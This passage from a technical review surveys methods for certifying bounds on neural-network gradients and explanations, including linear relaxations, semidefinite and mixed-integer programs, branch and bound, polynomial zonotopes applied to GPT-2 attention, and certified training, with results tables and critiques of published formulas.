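| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The original RecurJac program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues implemented its flat lines in their own program. The advantage of sloping lines over flat ones grows with depth, from a factor of about 4 with four layers to 12 with six on CIFAR-10, and from 5 to 28 on TinyImageNet. Their method took 8 seconds per image on the MNIST network, compared with 115 for the original RecurJac program, and 137 seconds on the larger TinyImageNet network.

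How close these limits are to the true values is hard to tell, because nobody could compute the exact values for networks of this size. The MNIST network's limit of 5,473, a total over 784 pixels, allows an average absolute derivative of about 7 per pixel. Small networks with 16 inputs can be checked with an exact solver. For one with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the true constant was 12.13 and the linear bounds gave 12.28.

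The precision depends heavily on the size of the box. On a slightly wider network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, the limits from sloping lines were:

| Half-width | RecurJac | Sloping lines | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 33.02 |
| 0.05 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 33.02 |
| 0.1 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 33.02 |
| 0.2 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 33.02 |

At 0.01, all the methods that use the box agree with the exact answer. At 0.2, the linear bounds give a limit of 40.34, which is looser than the product of layer norms, even though that product holds for every input. At least a sixth of the 40.34 is therefore overestimate.

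In one test, on the shallowest network, RecurJac's bound was slightly tighter than Shi and colleagues', at 15.45 compared with 16.00. The exact value was 15.42, and splitting the problem into cases lowered Shi and colleagues' bound to that figure. The difference probably comes from the forward run, since the sloping lines are at least as tight at every neuron when both methods start from the same limits on the neurons' inputs.

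A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a gradient, not how much it varies. For example, a linear model with large weights has a large constant, but its explanation is stable because its gradient never changes. A smaller test by Shi and colleagues comes closer to a gradient-range certificate. They trained a network with 512 neurons per hidden layer to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its whole range in the data, fixed the others, and checked whether the lower bound on the derivative with respect to that feature was positive. If so, raising the feature within that range cannot lower the person's score for high income.

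| Feature | Proved increasing by RecurJac | Proved increasing by sloping lines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved, for any person, that the model's output decreases as a feature increases. The gains are modest compared with those for image classifiers, but only one feature varied at a time, so fewer neurons were probably uncertain than in a box where every feature varies. Shi and colleagues expect a wider gap between the methods on larger models, but say that their method still has difficulty with networks such as ResNets, which have tens of convolutional layers.

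### Smooth activation functions

The slope of tanh or the sigmoid changes gradually, unlike a ReLU's, so linear functions of the neuron's input can approximate it. Shi and colleagues' method accepts these activation functions but bounds the slope only by its smallest and largest values. A method that keeps track of how the slope depends on the input must bound a product in which both factors vary.

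The standard ones are the McCormick inequalities, from a 1976 paper on optimisation. Let d lie in [dᴸ, dᵁ] and J lie in [L, U]. Each of the differences d − dᴸ, dᵁ − d, J − L and U − J is at least zero, so any product of two of them is as well. Expanding four such products gives the inequalities:

| Product that is at least zero | Resulting bound |
|---|---|
| (d − dᴸ)(J − L) | dJ ≥ dᴸJ + Ld − dᴸL |
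| (dᵁ − d)(U − J) | dJ ≥ dᵁJ + Ud − dᵁU |
| (dᵁ − d)(J − L) | dJ ≤ dᵁJ + Ld − dᵁL |
| (d − dᴸ)(U − J) | dJ ≤ dᴸJ + Ud − dᴸU |

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and likewise for the upper bounds. The earlier lines for ReLUs are special cases. With d in [0, 1], the lower bounds are Ld and J + Ud − U. Weighting them by U/(U − L) and −L/(U − L), respectively, cancels d and gives Shi and colleagues' lower line. Using only Ld and replacing d with its maximum, 1, gives RecurJac's flat line L.

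When both factors depend on the same input, the McCormick inequalities can give tighter limits than intervals. Suppose a slope equals t and the gradient it multiplies equals 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. The product is t − t², which never exceeds ¼, but intervals give an upper limit of 1. The two McCormick upper bounds are 1 − t and t, so the product is at most their average, which is ½ for every t. The two lower bounds are both 0, so the limits are [0, ½].

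Eiras, Bibi and colleagues used these inequalities in 2024 in ∂-CROWN, a method for checking physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Putting such a network's output and derivatives into the equation leaves a residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold. According to *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026), ∂-CROWN gives certified limits on the worst residual over a continuous region. Testing the residual at sample points can't do this, because a network can have a sharp spike between those points.

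Gründler and colleagues use plain intervals for the derivatives. They divide the region into boxes, bound the derivatives on each box, and keep subdividing where the error is largest. They prove that the gap between their upper and lower limits then shrinks to zero at a geometric rate. Their experiments have one or two input dimensions, where small boxes can cover the whole region. An image with 784 pixels has far too many dimensions for that, so loose bounds on each box matter more.

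Vertovec and colleagues (November 2025) needed gradient bounds to verify control barrier functions represented by neural networks. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a physical system, and the states where the number is at least zero form a region inside the safe set. Proving that a controller can keep the system in that region requires showing that the function's value cannot fall too quickly as the system moves. The value's rate of change is the function's gradient multiplied by the system's velocity, so a proof over a whole region requires bounds on the network's gradient.

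Their method moves back through the network one layer at a time. For layer k, it expresses the product of all later layers' derivatives as linear functions of uₖ, the inputs to that layer's neurons.

1. Bound each slope σ′(uₖ) by two parallel lines in uₖ, which touch the slope's curve from above and below.
2. The bounds on the later layers are linear in uₖ₊₁. Rewrite them in terms of uₖ with the lines that the ordinary forward run has already computed.
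3. Multiply the two sets of bounds using the McCormick inequalities, and average the two available bounds with equal weights.

Vertovec and colleagues say that ∂-CROWN requires an extra forward pass, which step 2 avoids by reusing the lines from the forward run. They then apply the McCormick inequalities again to multiply the gradient by the velocity. Using equal weights is a simplification, and optimising them could tighten the bounds.

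This design suits smooth activations but seems a poor choice for ReLUs. The paper bounds the slope of an uncertain ReLU by the constants 0 and 1, so these bounds have no linear dependence on the input. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the layer-by-layer products would give [1, 3] for x₁, the same range that intervals give in the backward run, while Shi and colleagues' approach gives exactly 2.

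The paper's formulas for tanh also appear to contain a mistake. For an interval that contains zero, the printed lower line is the tangent at the left end. On [−0.1, 3], this line rises to about 2.97 at the right end, where tanh is just under 1, so it is not a lower bound. A safe line would pass through the right end of the curve and be tangent to the curve at a negative point in the interval, or join the two ends if there is no such point. All the experiments use tanh, so their soundness depends on whether the released code uses a safe line.

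At face value, the program by Vertovec and colleagues is much faster than dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions. On two tasks using networks with two layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, it took 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. They used an old consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

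These proofs also rely on dividing the state space into small pieces. The larger network needed about 9,000 pieces, while one of the small networks needed 3 million and took 36 minutes. Such a division is feasible for a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, but the results give little idea of how tight the gradient bounds would be over a single box around an image.

### When the weights vary too

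When the weights vary as well as the input, linear bounds are no longer always tighter than intervals. Sosnin and colleagues extended the forward pass to this case by using intervals as the coefficients of the linear functions. The final bound then comes from interval multiplication and depends on the order in which the matrices are multiplied.

For example, suppose two neurons both copy an input x in [0, 1], and the output subtracts one from the other. Linear bounds multiply from the output towards the input, so they combine the weights first and give 1 − 1 = 0, which is exact. Multiplying intervals from the input forwards gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

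Now suppose the input is fixed at (1, 1), a neuron subtracts the input's second component from its first, and an uncertain weight w in [0, 1] multiplies the result. Going forwards gives w × 0 = 0. Going backwards gives coefficients in [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so the output interval is [−1, 1].

Sosnin and colleagues found in their experiments that linear bounds tended to be tighter than intervals for deeper networks, while intervals were sometimes tighter for shallow, wide ones. They therefore computed both and kept the tighter limit for each number, which is sound because the true value lies within both sets of bounds.

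They used only intervals for the backward pass. Their framework allows linear bounds to run through both passes together, but they found this looser in practice. They attribute this to the derivative of the loss, because linear bounds on the softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the constants 0 and 1. An explanation of a raw class score involves no softmax, so it avoids this problem. Linear bounds in the backward pass may therefore still be worth trying for a certificate against small changes in the weights, with intervals as a check.

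## Can the quadratic problem be solved exactly, or nearly so?

In the worked example at half-width 0.6, linear bounds limit each derivative to [−1, 2.5], while the true range is [0, 2]. The upper bound is too high because a product is relaxed, and the lower bound is too low because the slopes are allowed to vary independently of the input. Several methods that need more computation reduce one or both errors.

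### Semidefinite relaxation

For one hidden layer, the chain rule led to the problem of maximising ¼yᵀMy, where every entry of y lies between −1 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues rewrote yᵀMy as ⟨M, yyᵀ⟩, where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The objective is then linear in the matrix Y = yyᵀ. A matrix of this form has diagonal entries of at most 1, is positive semidefinite (zᵀYz ≥ 0 for every vector z) and has rank 1. Only the rank condition makes the problem non-convex. Dropping it gives the semidefinite relaxation:

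maximise ¼⟨M, Y⟩ over positive semidefinite Y with every Yⱼⱼ ≤ 1.

A solver can find the global maximum of this problem, which is at least as large as the original one.

The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors. So the relaxation replaces each number in y with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of numbers with a dot product. For MAXCUT on a triangle, the best division cuts two edges, but the relaxation reaches 2.25 with three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other.

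The same step works for a single derivative in a network with two hidden layers. In the worked example, rescale the slopes to [−1, 1] by setting Pᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 and Sᵢ = 2sᵢ − 1. Then

∂f/∂x₁ = ¼(2 + 2P₁ + 2S₂ + P₁S₁ + P₁S₂ + P₂S₂ − P₂S₁).

With unit vectors in place of the four variables and the constant 1, the largest value is about 2.17 and the smallest is −1. The limits for x₂ are the same, because swapping s₁ and s₂ turns one derivative into the other. The upper limit is tighter than the 2.5 from linear bounds but slightly above the exact free-slope value of 2.

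Adding constraints on individual products closes this gap. Since every slope lies in [0, 1], we have p₁s₁ ≤ s₁, p₁s₂ ≤ 1, p₂s₂ ≤ p₂ and p₂s₁ ≥ p₂ + s₁ − 1. Therefore

∂f/∂x₁ = p₁s₁ + p₁s₂ + p₂s₂ − p₂s₁ ≤ s₁ + 1 + p₂ − (p₂ + s₁ − 1) = 2.

The sloping lines missed this because they treat p₂(s₂ − s₁) as one product.

Polynomial optimisation adds such constraints systematically. It multiplies existing constraints together, introduces a variable for each new product, and requires a larger matrix to be positive semidefinite. Repeating this produces a hierarchy of relaxations whose bounds approach the exact answer. The computation required rises steeply, because at level k a problem with n variables needs a matrix with (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows. For 200 slopes, that is 201 rows at level 1 and 20,301 at level 2.

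Practical versions therefore leave out most of the products. LipOpt, the sparse method by Latorre and colleagues, uses the fact that each layer connects only to its neighbours. Shi and colleagues describe it as limited to smooth activation functions. Chen, Magron and colleagues ran a ReLU-compatible version on a network with 500 hidden neurons.

LipSDP, a semidefinite method from 2019, bounds the Lipschitz constant for changes measured by Euclidean length. In Shi and colleagues' tests on networks with 16 inputs, it took 11 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer and 103 seconds with 64. With 128, it returned no result within 1,000 seconds.

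Raghunathan and colleagues' programs took about ten minutes each to solve for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. Their method needs one program for each of the 45 pairs of digits, or about eight hours in total, but only once per network. At ten minutes each, the 1,568 programs for a gradient-range certificate would take about 11 days.

Optimisation theory offers a cheaper way to get a valid bound. Let N be the number of entries in y. For any vector c,

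⟨M, Y⟩ ≤ N · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σⱼ max(cⱼ, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. To see why, split ⟨M, Y⟩ into ⟨M − diag(c), Y⟩ + Σⱼ cⱼYⱼⱼ. The diagonal of Y adds up to at most N, which bounds the first part, and each Yⱼⱼ lies between 0 and 1, which bounds the second.

Any c gives a sound bound, and the best c gives the tightest, which equals the value of the semidefinite program. Training can therefore adjust c and the weights together, computing an eigenvalue at each step instead of solving a semidefinite program. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way. It misclassified 4.2% of clean test digits, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to about 16%, so the true worst-case error is between about 16% and 35%.

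The semidefinite bound was much less useful on networks trained in other ways. One network resisted attacks about as well as Raghunathan and colleagues' own, but was trained using a rival bound based on linear programming. The semidefinite bound on its error was 93%, while the rival bound was 26%. On Raghunathan and colleagues' network, the rival bound was 99%.

A relaxation is exact if its solution has rank 1. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) found that, for the forward pass alone, the relaxation is generally exact for one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and usually loose for several. It can be loose even for a single neuron. For example, if x = −1 and we want the smallest change to x that brings ReLU(x) within ρ of 1, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below ½ or at least 1, but not in between. Adding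 a backward pass seems unlikely to make exactness more common.

One can at least check for exactness after solving. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) derived a test that can confirm that a semidefinite bound on the local Lipschitz constant equals the true value. They describe these semidefinite programs as intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. One can do this by deleting neurons that are certainly off there and merging those that are certainly on into the next layer.

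### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some variables must be whole numbers. Jordan and Dimakis showed that a ReLU network's backward pass fits this form exactly. Their method, LipMIP, gives each uncertain neuron a variable d that equals the neuron's slope, either 0 or 1.

Two sets of constraints give d its meaning. Suppose a neuron's input u lies in [uᴸ, uᵁ], with uᴸ < 0 < uᵁ. The constraints

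(1 − d)uᴸ ≤ u ≤ d uᵁ

force u to be at least 0 when d = 1 and at most 0 when d = 0. Now let J be the gradient arriving from the later layers, with limits L and U. The McCormick inequalities, with 0 and 1 as the limits on d, make h equal to dJ:

h ≤ Ud, h ≥ Ld, h ≤ J − L(1 − d), h ≥ J − U(1 − d).

The four inequalities reduce to h = J when d = 1 and to h = 0 when d = 0. The same inequalities with u in place of J describe the ReLU in the forward pass. The whole calculation, from the input to the gradient, is then linear apart from the on-off variables.

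The inequalities Jordan and Dimakis print to link d to u are wrong. For a neuron whose input ranges from −3 to 1, they allow neither value of d when u = −2. A solver would then exclude every input that produces −2, so its limits could be too narrow. The version above avoids this error.

If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation, fixes some of the on-off variables, and discards combinations that cannot beat the best solution found so far. Stopping the solver at any time still gives a valid bound.

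In the worked example at half-width 0.599, which avoids the crease point (0.5, −0.5), the program has four on-off variables and returns the exact range [0, 2] for both features.

LipMIP's exact answers can be used to measure the errors of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed the largest gradient norm in boxes of half-width 0.1.

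| Method | Average time | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling random points | 0.3 seconds | 42% too low |
| LipMIP | 69 seconds | exact |
| Its linear relaxation | 0.2 seconds | 39% too high |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 seconds | 63% too high |
| LipSDP | 21 seconds | 114% too high |
| Product of layer norms | almost none | 213% too high |

The random sampling result suggests that testing explanations by trying perturbed inputs can be unreliable, even in networks this small. Which relaxation gives the tightest bound also depends on the network. On networks with 10 inputs and a larger box, the linear relaxation's bound was 362% too high, compared with 39% for LipSDP.

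LipMIP becomes too slow as networks grow. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it took 16 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer but failed to finish in 1,000 seconds with 64. Its bound at that point was 102.64, about three times the 33.02 obtained by multiplying the layer norms, so an exact method stopped early can be worse than the crudest bound.

Jordan and Dimakis also proved that even approximate answers are hard to compute in the worst case. They started from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a graph with no edge between any two of them. They built a network with one input and one neuron per point. An input near 1 means the point is in the set, and an input near −1 means it is out. Each neuron switches on only if its point is in the set and all the point's neighbours are out. With the weights they chose, each neuron that is on adds at most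 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient, so the largest possible norm is the size of the largest independent set.

A variant of the proof applies to a single derivative, which is what a gradient-range certificate bounds. This variant adds one input that feeds all of these neurons, so the derivative with respect to that input is proportional to the number of neurons that are on.

Independent set is among the hardest problems to approximate, and this hardness carries over to the gradient problem. Let d now be the size of the network's description. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d¹⁻ᶜ, for any constant c > 0. Intervals, linear bounds and semidefinite relaxations of a fixed level all run in polynomial time, so on some networks their limits must be wrong by nearly a factor of d. The review *Lipschitz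 Continuity in Deep Learning* (July 2026) still presents the hardness result and LipMIP as the state of exact computation for ReLU networks under these norms.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use general-purpose relaxations. A specialised program can split the problem into cases itself and use a faster bounding method in each one. It picks an uncertain neuron, creates one branch where the neuron is on and another where it is off, and bounds the gradient in each branch. The overall upper limit is the larger of the two upper limits, and the overall lower limit is the smaller of the two lower limits.

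In the worked example at half-width 0.6, x₁ runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.7. We split on the first neuron of layer 1, whose input is x₁ + x₂.

**In the off branch, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0**, which confines x₁ to [0.4, 0.5] and x₂ to [−0.5, −0.4]. Then x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.8, 1], so the other neuron of layer 1 is on. Since a₁ = 0, the first neuron of layer 2 receives −a₂ < 0 and is off. The second receives a₂ − 1, which lies in [−0.2, 0]. It reaches 0 only at (0.5, −0.5), where standard software also treats the neuron as off. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) throughout this branch.

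**On branch, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.** Here p₁ = 1, and collecting the terms in s₁ and s₂ gives

∂f/∂x₁ = (1 − p₂)s₁ + (1 + p₂)s₂,

∂f/∂x₂ = (1 + p₂)s₁ + (1 − p₂)s₂.

The coefficients in each line are nonnegative and add up to 2, so both derivatives lie in [0, 2] even if the remaining slopes vary freely.

Combining the branches gives the exact range [0, 2] for both features. The computed worst-case mean squared change from the original gradient (2, 2) falls from 9 to 4, which is the true value.

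The sloping lines would not give this result after one split, because they still bound p₂(s₂ − s₁) as one product, which gives [−0.5, 2.5] in the on branch. If we also split on the second neuron of layer 1, p₂ is fixed and the lines give [0, 2].

Each branch must also apply its own condition to the input. In the off branch, if we set p₁ = 0 but kept the full box, s₂ would remain uncertain and the lower limit for x₂ would still be −1.

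Splitting also helps with explanations because the attack tests can run on each branch separately, which removes many of the vectors that no input produces. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the target (1, 0), the test on the whole box could certify nothing. After a split, each branch contains a single gradient, and the test can certify any threshold below 0.5.

A network with m uncertain neurons can need up to 2ᵐ branches, so the choice of which neuron to split matters. In the worked example, with free slopes, splitting on any of the other three neurons would leave at least one lower limit at −1. Shi and colleagues choose by estimating how much relaxation error each split would remove. Their score is half the square of the width of J's range, multiplied by the weight with which that product enters the final bound. In the example, the score is 2 for both neurons in layer 1 and 0 for both in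 layer 2, so it correctly ranks layer 1 above layer 2 but does not distinguish the useful split in layer 1 from the useless one.

*LipBaB*, an earlier method of this kind, uses interval bounds in each branch and refines its upper limit until it reaches the exact Lipschitz constant, for any p-norm. *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends exact branch and bound to piecewise linear networks more generally. It computes a lower limit for a branch only when the branch contains no uncertain neurons, since the gradient is then constant and the limit is exact. When the upper and lower limits meet, the answer is proved. The starting region can be the whole input space.

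Shi and colleagues compared several methods on networks with 16 inputs. They allowed their own splitting method 60 seconds and the mixed-integer and semidefinite solvers 1,000 seconds.

| Method | 64 neurons per hidden layer | 128 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 33.02 | 49.39 |
| LipMIP | 102.64, stopped | 456.89, stopped |
| LipSDP | 27.27 in 103 seconds | no result |
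| LipBaB | 30.59 in 63 seconds | 73.71 in 61 seconds |
| Sloping lines | 17.45 in 6 seconds | 35.66 in 7 seconds |
| Sloping lines with splitting | 16.30 in 14 seconds | 28.69 in 60 seconds |

The comparison with LipSDP is not quite fair, because Shi and colleagues had to convert its figures from Euclidean length by multiplying by 4. LipBaB found the exact answer in 3 seconds with 32 neurons per layer, but beyond that size it needed too many branches because its intervals were loose. It seems better to spend time on tighter bounds first and branch afterwards.

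Splitting helps less on larger networks. Shi and colleagues used it to lower the average limit from 688 to 397 in under a minute on a fully connected digit classifier, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 on a convolutional one. To save time, they did not try it on their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks. A user who only needs the limits to meet a threshold can discard each branch as soon as its limits do so, and may finish long before the limits are exact.

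No finite number of splits makes the slope of a smooth activation function constant. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* that smooth networks have no general complete formulation comparable to mixed-integer programs for ReLU networks. Splitting can still narrow each neuron's interval until the linear bounds are tight enough.

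Choosing where to split is then harder, because zero is no longer the natural place. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on its two sides. It precomputes these points and stores them in a table. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, splitting raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. The experiments concern outputs, but the method also splits the inputs to multiplications, which a backward pass through a smooth network would require.

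Entesari and Fazlyab instead bound the network's curvature. They expand the output to second order around the centre of the region and bound the error with a limit on how fast the second derivatives change. This method also bounds outputs, but a limit on the second derivatives restricts how far the gradient can move, so their intermediate results could serve as a coarse gradient certificate.

### Sets that keep products

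Intervals and linear bounds lose precision when they multiply two quantities that depend on the same input. A polynomial zonotope is a set that avoids this loss by describing each quantity as a polynomial in shared variables α₁, α₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials gives another polynomial in the same variables, so both operations are exact.

Take the earlier example of a slope t multiplied by a gradient 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. Writing t = ½ + ½α gives

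t(1 − t) = (½ + ½α)(½ − ½α) = ¼ − ¼α².

Since α² lies between 0 and 1, the exact range of the product is [0, ¼]. Intervals gave an upper limit of 1, and the McCormick inequalities gave ½.

A certificate still needs the largest value of the resulting polynomial, which is hard to find in general. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a simple bound for quadratics. If q(α) = c + aᵀα + αᵀHα with H symmetric, then

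q(α) ≤ c + Σₖ |aₖ| + Σₖ max(0, Hₖₖ) + 2 Σₖ<ₗ |Hₖₗ|.

Each term on the right is the largest value of the matching term on the left. The diagonal terms contribute max(0, Hₖₖ) instead of |Hₖₖ| because a square is never negative. The bound is sound but often loose because different terms may reach their maxima at different points. For α − α² it gives 1, while the true maximum is ¼.

Polynomial zonotopes are less helpful for ReLU networks, because the slope of an uncertain neuron jumps from 0 to 1 and is not a polynomial in the input, so each such slope needs a new independent variable. In the worked example at half-width 0.6, applying the bound to the rescaled formula gives limits of (2 − 4 − 4)/4 = −1.5 and (2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5, a wider interval than the [−1, 2.5] from sloping lines. The approach is more promising for smooth activation functions, whose slopes a polynomial can approximate closely.

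Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied these sets to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. A head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, then turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Both vectors depend on the input, so each score is a sum of bilinear terms. The method bounds these scores rather than input gradients, but the algebra is the same.

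For a given token, they certify that the token receiving the most attention stays the same throughout a box. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they only need to show that this token's score stays above every other token's. In a first layer with no normalisation before the scores, the difference between two scores is exactly quadratic in the perturbation, so the bound above applies directly. Where normalisation comes first, as in the language model GPT-2, they add a proven limit on the extra error.

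The table shows how often each method certified the leading token. The search column gives the share of cases in which a strong attack failed to change that token, so no sound method can certify a larger share.

| Network and layer | Polynomial sets | Linear bounds | Intervals | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
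| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

The first-layer result is impressive for a network with 124 million parameters, and computing it took about 5 seconds per input. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per input. Multiplying a polynomial with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms produces h₁h₂ terms, so the method has to keep only the largest and enclose the rest in a box.

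The results beyond the first layer are weaker as guarantees. To avoid carrying polynomials through every layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation at the original input and add an allowance for the error. For each number fᵢ that those layers compute, the main part of the allowance is

ε · max over the box of ‖∇fᵢ(z) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖₁.

They estimate this maximum from 30 sampled points and enlarge it by a safety factor. The sampled maximum may be lower than the true one by an unknown amount, so no safety factor can guarantee an upper bound.

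They describe their results as sound because a proven bound on the error also exists, but the production runs use the sampled estimate. On a small four-layer transformer, the proven bound was at least 75 times larger than that estimate, so using it would probably give far fewer certificates. A search over 450 combinations of input and box size found no counterexample, which is good evidence that the estimate is usually large enough.

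They had to sample the largest change in an input gradient over a box. A gradient-range certificate for the earlier layers would bound this change, and tight enough bounds would turn these multi-layer results into proofs.

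## Can a network be trained so that its explanations can be certified?

A more precise bounding method can certify more explanations, and so can training the network so that even a crude method gives narrow limits. Interval propagation suits such training because it takes little compute and ordinary training software can differentiate its limits with respect to the weights. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the widths of the limits to the training loss.

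### The gradient-certification loss

For a training input x with computed limits [vᵢᴸ, vᵢᵁ] on the derivative for feature i, the training loss is

L(x) + α Σᵢ (vᵢᵁ − vᵢᴸ),

where L is the ordinary loss and α sets the weight of the penalty. The limits cover a box of half-width ε_t around x and, optionally, weights that vary by a fraction γ_t. These training values can differ from the ε and γ that a user certifies later.

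If the computed widths are all zero, the gradient is constant over the box, so the network is linear there. Wicker and colleagues illustrate this on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. As they increased ε_t or γ_t, the boundary between the classes straightened until the network was a linear classifier. No straight line separates the crescents, so a strong enough penalty must reduce accuracy.

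The argument holds when the explained quantity is a score. The gradient of the logistic loss also depends on the network's confidence, so in a ReLU network it is constant over a box only if the score is constant there. Penalising the loss gradient therefore imposes a stricter requirement.

Training follows the derivative of the penalty, so in a ReLU network it can miss changes to a bias that would lower the penalty. In the worked example at half-width 0.4, the interval limits on both derivatives are [−1, 3], so the penalty is 8 before multiplying by α. Raising the bias of the first neuron in layer 2 from 0 to 1.5 moves the crease at x₂ = 0 out of the box. That neuron then stays on throughout the box, the true gradient is (2, 2) everywhere in it, and the penalty falls to 4. (It doesn't reach 0 because the intervals still wrongly mark the other neuron as uncertain.) But the penalty stays at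 8 until the bias passes 1.4 and then drops in one jump, so its derivative with respect to the bias is zero until then. Halving the output weights also lowers the penalty to 4, and every small step in that direction lowers it.

For a ReLU network's score, then, the penalty mainly pushes training towards smaller weights along paths through uncertain neurons. If the explanation is of the loss, the biases get some training signal, because the limits depend on the range of the scores. A smooth activation function such as softplus would also give the biases some signal, since its slope changes gradually.

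### Penalties that give no guarantee

Researchers had already tried several penalties to make explanations more stable. The simplest adds the squared size of the input gradient to the loss. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this penalty made predictions at least as robust as adversarial training did, while slightly more than doubling the training time per batch. But the penalty applies only at the points where it is evaluated during training, and the gradient can be large a short distance away.

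A second kind of penalty uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues derived theoretical bounds on how far an attacker could manipulate an explanation and used them to develop three defences: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), smoother activation functions and minimising the Hessian. Minimising the Hessian requires a smooth activation function, as Ghorbani and colleagues' attack did. On the half-moons, Wicker and colleagues found that the Hessian penalty made the boundary smooth but not straight.

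A third approach searches for the worst case during training. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) runs an attack on each training input to find a nearby input with a very different explanation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It was designed for integrated gradients, an explanation that averages the gradient along a line between two inputs and multiplies it by the difference between them. Wicker and colleagues adapted the loss to plain gradients:

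L(x) + α max over x′ in T of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖₁.

The attack gives only a lower bound on this maximum, whereas interval limits give an upper bound.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared adversarial search, a curvature penalty and ordinary adversarial training, using 500 CIFAR-10 images for each attack. Adversarial search gave the most robust explanations but took longer to train and reduced accuracy more. It was also sensitive to the initial weights, and the comparison used its best result from several attempts.

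Adversarial training on predictions seems less dependable. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that it made explanations more robust on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Bhusal and colleagues added a filter that smooths the network's intermediate feature maps, which recovered some of the stability that adversarial training had lost. The 65 participants in a study rated the resulting explanation maps as more trustworthy. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% when the filter was added.

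None of these methods proves anything during training, but one can run the certification on the finished network, and the result is equally valid however the network was trained. Wicker and colleagues certified networks this way on MNIST, using boxes with a half-width of 0.0125, and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, using a half-width of 0.02. They chose small boxes so that the rival methods would show some robustness. The rival penalties made explanations harder to attack, and the squared-gradient penalty also produced some certificates, though fewer than the gradient-certification loss.

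Certified training for predictions doesn't solve the problem either. Gowal and colleagues' method uses forward interval limits to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. On the half-moons, it did not make the classifier linear even with a heavy penalty, but on PneumoniaMNIST it narrowed the gradient limits. Wicker and colleagues measured their average width over 100 test images as 10.199 with ordinary training and 0.026 with this method.

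They then report a gap of two orders of magnitude between robust-prediction training and their own training, but don't give a third number. If taken literally, this puts their average near 0.0003. The sentence may instead be missing a number, and 0.026 may be the figure for their method.

### Experiments on tables, digits and medical images

The experiments measure two rates. Attack robustness is the share of test inputs on which a gradient-based attack fails. Certified robustness is the share on which the interval limits prove that every attack fails. The true share of robust inputs lies between them.

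| Dataset | Network | A successful attack | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, German Credit | Two layers of 256 neurons | Puts gender among the five largest derivatives | None found |
| MNIST | Fully connected, and small convolutional | Moves the explanation to a corner | 2 points per 0.01 of ε_t |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Small convolutional | Same | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Small convolutional | Same | 5% |
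| BloodMNIST | Small convolutional | Same | 20% |

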